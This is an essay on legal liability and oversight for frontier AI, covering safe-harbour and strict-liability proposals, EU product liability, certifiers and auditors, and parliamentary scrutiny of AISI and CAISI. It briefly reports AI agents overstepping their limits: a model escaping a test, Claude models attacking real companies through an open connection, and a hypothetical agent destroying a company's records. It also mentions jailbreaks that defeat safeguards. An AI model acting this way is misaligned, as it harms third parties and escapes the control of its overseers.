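Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the handling of GPT-5.6, has proposed a bargain for AI. Under the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

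A developer would lose that protection in any of these situations:

- It behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
- The private body withdraws its certificate because it did not comply with the standards.
- The commission revokes the private body's licence, which ends the protection of every developer that body has certified.

The last rule gives developers a reason to avoid a lenient certifier, since one client's disaster could expose all of its clients to liability. Ball admits that the rule is a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it because it would punish careful developers along with the careless one. If revocation affected only later harm, it would also do nothing for the victims whose injuries had revealed the problem.

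Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue a phone company over a fraudster's calls. He argues that because intelligence is involved in everything people do, almost any misuse of an AI model is foreseeable, and a developer could become liable for the misdeeds of a whole society. He adds that only about half the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

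Comparing AI developers to phone companies works better for ordinary fraud than for hacking. A phone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but AI developers already test their models for hacking ability and train classifiers to block dangerous requests. A court could ask whether they did this competently without holding them liable for everything their customers do.

Ball's safe harbour would protect the developer in the hospital case unless it had been more than ordinarily careless. It would not have protected OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, because he would keep developers liable for their own use of their models, including when a model escapes from a test. He also suggests weaker versions, in which the protection stops at, say, $500 million of property damage, or a certificate creates only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

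California's legislature considered a similar idea and then retreated from it. Fathom, an AI safety non-profit where Ball is a fellow, backed the bill, SB 813, and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The March 2025 version would have given a complete defence to anyone facing a claim over a certified model, unless they had intended the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

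In response to such objections, the bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that contrary evidence could overcome. The bill stalled that year, and successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed what remained. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent auditors, but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim, which is roughly how courts would have treated it without the law.

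Other states are considering the idea. The Virginia General Assembly has ordered a feasibility study in *SB 384* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would protect developers much more than California's law does. It would create a presumption against liability if a licensed body had verified the model against the particular risk that caused the injury.

| Proposal or law | Effect of the certificate or audit | What the injured person must show |
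|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Bars claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, April 2025 amendment | Presumption of due care | Evidence to the contrary |
| SB 813 as enacted | Evidence only | Ordinary negligence |
| Ohio's HB 628 as introduced | Presumption against liability | Listed misconduct that caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence |

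Ohio's list of misconduct includes reckless behaviour, misleading the verifier, hiding newly identified risks and ignoring a repair that the verifier ordered, but not ordinary carelessness. If a developer told the verifier everything and did what it was told, the hospital family would lose even if a sensible engineer would have done more.

How far a certificate protects a developer also depends on which harms it covers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would have the Commerce Department license private bodies to assess the largest developers. These bodies would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A favourable assessment would be reasonable evidence of care after a disaster on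 that scale, but it would prove very little about an attack that killed one patient.

### Strict liability

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). A government review would not reduce this liability, because a developer would have to pay even if its model had passed every test. Harm counts as catastrophic if, in one event or over 12 months, it includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

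The bill covers general-purpose models that could cause such harm and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. If several developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the full amount, which they could then divide among themselves. A company that publishes its model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Universities, end users and businesses that only use a model would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims for smaller harms.

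The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies hold the evidence. The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own if they think AI is socially useful. The bill's computing threshold is a weak point because developers can make dangerous models with less computation as their methods improve. Ball notes that the first models trained to reason at length fell below many earlier thresholds.

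The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that relying on lawsuits of any kind can give a selfish company a reason not to investigate risks. An investigation creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use to prove what caused the harm and that the developer knew about the risk. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their own products can do.

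Strict liability would only partly solve this, because a developer could still face punitive damages if evidence showed that it knew of the danger. Strict liability could also make some developers less careful. If a criminal downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, victims may never learn which model the criminal used, so a developer can reduce the chance of a successful claim by publishing the weights. Under negligence law, a court might at least treat the decision to publish them as careless.

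Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion that can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, assuming that the company cares only about money and can lose no more than its assets.

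| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's cost plus expected liability under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but strict liability leads the company to choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful company can escape liability. On these figures, it helps only if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable. The company will then choose that programme, because paying $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the company will still choose the basic one and accept the risk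 of bankruptcy.

This supports his main conclusion, that the law must require developers to investigate risks and must empower independent people to check their work before anyone is hurt. Ramakrishnan also suggests increasing the damages a negligent developer pays if it did not use independent evaluators.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union already holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and a new directive explicitly extends this to software. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier releases such as GPT-6.2 Astra stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially.

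The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, although the directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property or data. If the hospital were in Munich, the patient's family could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not.

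When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the relevant safety requirements and any recall or other safety intervention by a competent authority. An order from the AI Office to restrict a model would help the family's case, although it would not by itself prove a defect. If the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. No court has decided whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models count as such requirements.

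Compliance helps the manufacturer much less. It is a complete defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, as it might if a privacy law forced a developer to switch off the monitoring that would have caught the criminal. The defence does not cover a developer that met a minimum standard or voluntarily adopted a bad fix from AISI.

The directive also deals with the secrecy that worries the Future of Life Institute. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its correspondence with government testers. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

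The family would find it hardest to show that a criminal's successful use of the model made it defective. Under the directive, that depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect. The family would have a good argument if the safeguards failed against a simple, well-known jailbreak, but a much weaker one if an expert took months to defeat them.

### Who pays for a safe harbour?

In the hospital case, a safe harbour could leave the family unable to recover damages from anyone. The criminal may be abroad or have no money, the American government may be immune, and the certificate would protect the developer from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to immunity because it forces injured people to bear losses they are not responsible for.

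Supporters of safe harbours reply that the protection persuades developers to accept outside checks, and that preventing an attack is better than compensating for it. They can be right. Suppose that without certification there would be 100 victims a year, of whom 40 would win compensation and 60 would not. If certification cuts the number of victims to 60 but bars their claims, 60 people still go without compensation, but the other 40 are never harmed.

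| | Victims | Compensated | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Certification with a safe harbour | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Certification without a safe harbour | 60 | 24 | 36 |

The last row assumes that developers would seek certification without the reward, in which case the safe harbour denies 24 people compensation and achieves nothing. The outcome could be worse still if certified developers took less care. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional shields reduce the incentive to go beyond the required standard, and could freeze safety practices while the science is still at an early stage.

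There is good reason to doubt that the leading developers need this reward. They already give AISI early access without protection from lawsuits. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom's own co-founder, Andrew Freedman, said that certifying bodies for AI safety would emerge whatever state legislatures did. California's law will be a better test once developers can choose an approved auditor, because they will get no immunity for doing so.

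Liability protection might still encourage developers to be candid. A developer can hand over a model but withhold its own worst findings, for the reasons Ramakrishnan gives. Ohio's bill addresses this by making protection depend on disclosure, but that protection comes at the expense of the developer's victims. Legislators could instead bar lawyers from using voluntary disclosures to seek punitive damages, which would not affect victims' ordinary compensation. They could also adopt Ramakrishnan's proposal for higher damages against negligent developers that had refused independent evaluation. That would give developers a similar reason to accept a review, and the cost would fall on those that refused.

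## What do contractors, auditors and certifiers answer for?

Private organisations already do much of the checking of AI models, and some legislators want to rely on them more. What such an organisation answers for depends on who hired it and what its result allows others to do. A laboratory that tests a model for CAISI works for the government. An auditor that the law requires a developer to hire works for the developer, although regulators and the public also read the results. A certifier decides whether a manufacturer may sell a product.

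| | Contractor testing for a government | Auditor the developer must hire | Certifier whose certificate permits sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The developer | The manufacturer |
| Who may rely on the result | The government | The developer, and regulators to a limited extent | Regulators, buyers and users |
| Who can sue over bad work | The government, and outsiders unless the contractor was following official instructions | The developer, but outsiders only rarely | The manufacturer, and injured users in some countries |
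| Example | A laboratory testing models for CAISI | Illinois's audits from 2028 | The bodies that approve medical devices in the EU |

Irregular's open internet connection let Claude models attack real companies. Irregular was working for a developer under a private contract, so it has none of the protections described below.

### Contractors working for a government

Suppose CAISI pays a private laboratory to test how well models can hack. Officials want realistic tests, so they tell the laboratory to leave the internet connection open. An AI agent strays outside the exercise and destroys a small company's customer records.

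The company cannot hold the government liable for the laboratory's mistakes, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes "any contractor with the United States". In *Logue v. United States* (1973), a federal prisoner killed himself in a Texas county jail that held him under a government contract. The Supreme Court held that the jail's staff were not federal employees, because the government had no authority over how they worked. In a 1976 case the Court asked whether the government supervised a contractor's day-to-day operations. A laboratory that chooses its own methods is therefore a contractor, but a tester who works at CAISI's offices under a CAISI manager might count as an employee.

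The company could still sue over federal officials' own acts, such as choosing an incompetent laboratory or giving it a dangerous instruction, but the discretionary function exception usually protects those decisions.

The laboratory has its own defence as a government contractor. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), landowners sued a contractor whose work to improve navigation on the Missouri River had washed away some of their land. The US Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had authorised and directed the work and Congress had the power to order it. A contractor loses this protection if it goes beyond its instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had told a marketing company to send recruitment texts only to people who had agreed to receive them. The company was accused of texting people who had not agreed, and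 the Court refused to protect it.

Lawyers often call the *Yearsley* rule "derivative immunity", but the Supreme Court decided in February 2026 that it is only a defence. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, people held at a private immigration detention centre sued the operator over work it made them do. The Court ruled unanimously that a contractor cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects its *Yearsley* argument before trial, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). A laboratory that loses the argument early must therefore go through a trial before it can appeal, which strengthens the victim's position in settlement talks.

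The company's prospects depend on why the connection was open.

| Why the connection was open | Claim against the laboratory | Claim against the government |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory ignored an instruction to close it | Possible | Barred, because the laboratory is a contractor |
| Officials ordered it open after weighing the risks | Probably fails under *Yearsley* | Probably barred as a policy decision |
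| Officials ordered it open although a binding rule forbade this | Uncertain, because the officials may have lacked authority | Possible |

In the first case the company can sue the laboratory, but a small laboratory may be unable to pay. In the second case the company has nobody to sue, even if the decision was bad. The landowners in *Yearsley* were better off, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for land it takes for public use. A company would struggle to argue that the government had "taken" records that an AI agent deleted by accident.

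An English victim would face a smaller gap in liability. Under the Crown Proceedings Act, a department is liable for an independent contractor's wrongs only if a private customer would be, and a private customer usually isn't. But the contractor would seldom have a defence just because officials had told it to do something careless.

### A sunken cargo and an injured passenger

Certifiers can owe a duty to strangers, and two English cases show where the courts have drawn the line.

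In February 1986 the cargo ship *Nicholas H* anchored off Puerto Rico with a crack in its hull. A surveyor from its classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first recommended permanent repairs in a dry dock. The owners objected to the cost, and he accepted temporary welding instead. The welds failed soon after the ship sailed, and it sank with its whole cargo of lead and zinc.

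International shipping rules limited what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo's owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner. They sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords rejected the claim by four votes to one, even assuming the surveyor had been careless. The shipping rules had long divided the risk of loss between shipowners and cargo owners, and both bought insurance on that basis. Allowing the claim would have upset this arrangement and added another layer of insurance. The majority also feared that societies working for the safety of everyone at sea would become more defensive.

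In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a kit-built aircraft as airworthy although its builder had fitted a gearbox that did not match the propeller. The aircraft crashed, injuring a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the flying association he worked for owed the passenger a duty of care, but it did not decide whether they had been careless. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without their approval, and a passenger is entitled to expect that such an inspector has taken care, even if the passenger has never heard of him. The case also concerned personal injury rather than the loss of insurable cargo, and no treaty divided the risk between the parties.

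If a criminal used a certified AI model to attack a hospital, an injured patient would have more in common with the passenger than with the cargo owners, because she could not have bargained with the certifier or limited her exposure to the model. But her injury, unlike the passenger's, would result from a criminal's misuse, and English courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime. As with a claim against AISI, her argument would be strongest if the developer could not have released the model without the certificate.

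A certifier that works on a government's behalf may also try to claim the government's immunity. After a ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people, survivors and victims' relatives sued the Italian companies that had certified the ship on behalf of Panama. In *LG v Rina* (2020), the European Court of Justice ruled that the companies could use Panama's immunity to stop an Italian court from hearing the case only if they had exercised public powers, and it regarded their checks as largely technical.

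### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Under EU law it needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to assess products. PIP chose and paid a German one, TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV's job was to check PIP's design documents and quality-control system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison for fraud. PIP had collapsed by then, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV.

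Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not meet the rules, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court accepted that the rules existed partly to protect patients, but left it to each country's law whether a patient could claim compensation from a notified body that broke them.

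Courts in Germany and France then reached different results.

- **Germany.** The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because the lower court had found no warning signs that should have prompted TÜV to investigate. In February 2020, in a claim by a health insurer, the same court held that the rules on notified bodies do protect patients, so a body that breaks them can be liable. It sent that case back to the lower court.
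- **France.** A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent, in a case that involved about 2,700 women.

The certifier and the fraud were the same in both countries, so the rulings differed mostly because the judges disagreed about what TÜV should have noticed. The *Schmitt* rule makes this question decisive. It also gives notified bodies an incentive to read few records, because they have no duty to look further unless they find warning signs. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices partly addresses this problem by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

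PIP's insurance did not cover all the patients either, because its French policy applied only to operations carried out in France. In 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled that a German patient could not rely on the EU treaties' ban on discrimination by nationality to claim on that policy.

An AI developer could mislead a certifier as PIP did, by supplying a safer version of its model than the one it sells. A certifier that tests only the version supplied, on an agreed date, would not discover the switch. It would need to be able to run unannounced tests on the model that customers use.

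### The 737 MAX

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. US law lets the FAA, the aviation regulator, authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and it paid and managed them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to them. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

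The aircraft's new software, called MCAS, could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and that the FAA's certification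 engineers had not understood the change.

Boeing bore almost all the legal consequences. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this went to its airline customers, $500 million went to the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a fine. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but they made a new one in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. Boeing also accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight. The only individual to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA, was acquitted in 2022.

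The FAA had to answer to Congress and investigators, but anyone who sued it over the certification would have had to overcome *Varig*. The delegation could also have helped the government's defense. In *Leone v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court held that private doctors who examined pilots for the FAA were not federal employees, so the government did not have to pay for their mistakes.

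Neither of these two cases had both an independent certifier and a manufacturer able to pay compensation. TÜV was independent of PIP, but when PIP collapsed, the women had to rely on proving that TÜV had been careless. The families in the Boeing case could claim from a manufacturer with the money to pay, but Boeing's certifiers were its own staff, which made their checks less trustworthy. Legislators who set up private checks on AI need to provide for both independence and compensation.

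In December 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work faces penalties.

### Insurance under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric identification systems and AI in medical devices. A notified body must be independent of the company whose systems it assesses, and it may not help design those systems or advise the company on them. Article 31 also requires it to take out "appropriate" liability insurance, unless its member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. It remains fully responsible for any work it subcontracts.

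The Act sets no minimum amount of insurance and does not say when a notified body must compensate an injured person. National courts will have to decide when compensation is due, as they did after *Schmitt*, and they may disagree again. If a court finds that a victim has no claim against the notified body, the body's insurance is of little use to the victim. Certifiers are also not among the businesses that the EU's new Product Liability Directive requires to pay for defective products without proof of carelessness.

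General-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra do not need a notified body's certificate, so the insurance rule would not apply if a criminal used one to attack a hospital.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

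The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of the most heavily trained models if their annual revenue is above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

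The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. The auditor does not have to test any model or decide whether the framework is good enough. If the framework is weak, a criminal could therefore use the developer's model to attack a hospital even though the auditor did its job perfectly.

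The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

An auditor who signs a careless or false report faces no penalty under the Act. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The Act gives victims no right to sue over violations, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so a victim could try to sue the auditor for negligence. The Act doesn't require auditors to carry insurance.

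That claim would be difficult. Courts have long limited when financial auditors are liable to people who are not their clients. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on its accounts when buying its shares. The judges wanted to avoid unlimited liability to an unlimited number of readers. A patient injured in a hospital attack would have a better argument than an investor, because her loss was physical. Under section 324A of the *Restatement*, however, she would still need evidence, for example that a developer dropped a safety measure because the auditor had wrongly told it that the measure was working.

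### Licensed verifiers in Congress

Under the draft Great American AI Act, which two members of the House released in June 2026, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to check the largest developers. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these verifiers would also judge whether a developer had done enough to reduce catastrophic risks. They would report every six months, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. They would be immune from claims over losses from any model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

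The same sponsors introduced a revised version of this scheme in July as the FRONTIER Act. It went to two U.S. House of Representatives committees. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, not CAISI, would issue the licences. The bill would require two kinds of check:

| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | At least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years | At least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years |
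| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Federal licence | Not required | Required |
| Immunity | None | Broad |

The bill has stricter rules on independence than Illinois's law. An applicant for a verifier's licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The verifier must also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. But the developer still hires the verifier, and the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations.

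The immunity would cover claims over catastrophic harm from a model that a licensed verifier had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a business that lost only property could never claim. The claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Under the bill's definition, which comes from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines, the verifier must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk. The court would have to find no wilful misconduct if the verifier had followed the bill's requirements and the official guidance.

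This produces an odd result, because the bill treats harm to people as catastrophic only if more than 50 are killed or seriously injured. If a criminal's attack killed one patient, the verifier would probably have no immunity from her family's claim, though the family would still have to establish a duty of care. None of the families could sue the verifier for carelessness if the same attack killed 51 patients. The verifier would therefore have the most protection when it failed at the task the government had licensed it to do.

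There is a serious argument for limiting assessors' liability: a firm that charges a few million dollars for an assessment cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster and may not find an insurer willing to cover one. Without a limit, competent organisations might refuse the work. This argument supports a cap backed by compulsory insurance, as in the SAFETY Act's designations, but not immunity for carelessness. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers protects them without requiring insurance. It forbids verifiers to make knowing misrepresentations but sets fines only for developers. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, which would not compensate the people already hurt.

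The bill is also unclear about whether subcontractors are immune. A verifier could hire a specialist to run hacking tests but would remain fully responsible for the assessment. The specialist would "stand in the place of" the verifier and take on its obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed organisations. A court might have to decide whether the specialist was immune or was the only party victims could sue.

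If Congress passed the bill, Illinois's audits might never begin. The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers in this area, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose who checks it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and help fund them through industry fees. An auditor could then report problems without worrying that the developer would replace it the next year. The clearinghouse would need protection from political pressure, because officials could assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company. Injured people would still gain little unless Congress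 required the auditors to carry insurance and allowed victims to claim on it.

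## How do state safety bodies answer outside the courts?

State safety bodies answer to ministers, legislators, auditors, people who request official records and, after a disaster, public inquiries. These forums rarely award compensation, but they can examine issues that a negligence case would never cover, such as whether ministers gave the testers enough money or power. In 2026 British MPs got some answers about AI testing, often late. Members of Congress and US campaigners got fewer, because the White House kept its testing framework secret and restricted what CAISI could publish.

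### What each forum can compel

British ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, so Narayan answers MPs' questions about AISI, but MPs cannot force a minister to give an informative reply. Commons committees can summon witnesses and papers, but civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers, and the House rarely punishes anyone who refuses a summons. In 2019 the House found the political campaigner Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee and admonished him. He became the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

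| Forum | What it can demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Witnesses and papers | The House rarely enforces a summons |
| US congressional committee | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | The majority party usually controls subpoenas |
| UK National Audit Office | Departments' records | It may not question the merits of a policy |
| US inspector general | Almost all of a department's records | The president can dismiss the inspector |
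| Judicial review | A legal justification for a decision | There must be a decision to challenge |
| Freedom of information request | Copies of records | Security, commercial and policy exemptions |
| UK public inquiry | Documents and sworn evidence, on pain of prosecution | A minister decides whether to hold one and what it covers |

American committees have stronger powers than British ones, but the minority party can seldom use them. In August 2026 the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, for a briefing on a research programme unrelated to AI testing, and admitted they could not compel him to testify.

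The National Audit Office could examine whether AISI spends its budget well, but not whether AISI should have the power to block models. An American inspector general works inside a department and can explain a technical failure there, as the Transportation Department's did after the 737 MAX crashes. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so an inspector investigating a White House decision might reasonably fear being fired.

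In a judicial review, a judge decides whether an official acted lawfully and can cancel the decision. This works best against a formal act, such as the export licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A judge may have nothing to cancel if AISI merely tells a developer it has no concerns, or if a government makes an informal request, such as the White House's to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

If an attack on a Manchester hospital killed a patient, an inquest would probably be the first forum to examine her death. A coroner can demand evidence and send AISI a report calling for action to prevent more deaths. AISI would have to reply within 56 days, but would not have to do what the coroner asked.

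### Parliament's questions about AISI

In January 2026 an MP asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models AISI was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI would publish results where it could.

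The earlier refusal seems to have been broader than necessary. A developer could fairly object if a minister revealed an unannounced product, but this question concerned models that were already public, and by July Narayan was willing to name three developers that gave AISI early access. After an attack, MPs would first need to know whether AISI had seen the model.

Two committee chairs wrote to complain or ask questions in September. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI had finally offered a date during the party conference recess, when members were unavailable. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should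 work with Parliament.

AISI spent part of that time dealing with the aftermath of its own July incident, which may explain some of the delay. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), AISI gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies had given theirs. The committee's public complaint may have helped secure AISI's appearance, though AISI had already begun discussing dates when Byrne wrote.

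The House of Commons published the letter Onwurah wrote after the Hugging Face breach, in which she requested a reply by 18 September. She asked about reporting rules, voluntary commitments and how confident the government was in developers' own safety tests. She also challenged a possible conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Narayan is not known to have published a reply.

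He did address some of the same ground three days after she wrote, in a written statement to the Commons. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) covered the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Because the statement was written, MPs could not question him as he made it. He explained that an agent received a task and that how it did the task "was decided by the agent alone". That description is generous to AISI, which made mistakes in setting up its test.

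A letter to Byrne later that month was prompt but uninformative. Narayan (2026) took a week to answer a question about regulation. He confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about it, enclosed a newspaper article he had published, and said the government was considering all options.

MPs can keep pressing the government through select committees. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed incident reporting, compensation and whistleblower protection among the gaps it found. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027. Ministers must then publicly accept or reject each recommendation, but they can reject them all.

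### The order to stop publishing

CAISI's staff had much less freedom to explain themselves. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report. The instruction came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

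Publishing a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal repeat the attack, and a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them. These risks are good reasons to withhold methods and to delay a result until the developer has fixed the problem, but much weaker reasons to hide CAISI's overall conclusion or the fact that it tested a model. AISI, for example, published its Zero Energy result in December without including instructions for the attack.

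The pause also had exceptions. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Its developer had published the weights, so criminals could also learn from this finding about a model that nobody could recall. If the finding was safe to publish, security alone is a weak reason to suppress a similar one about an American model that the developer can still repair, unless the American model is much more dangerous.

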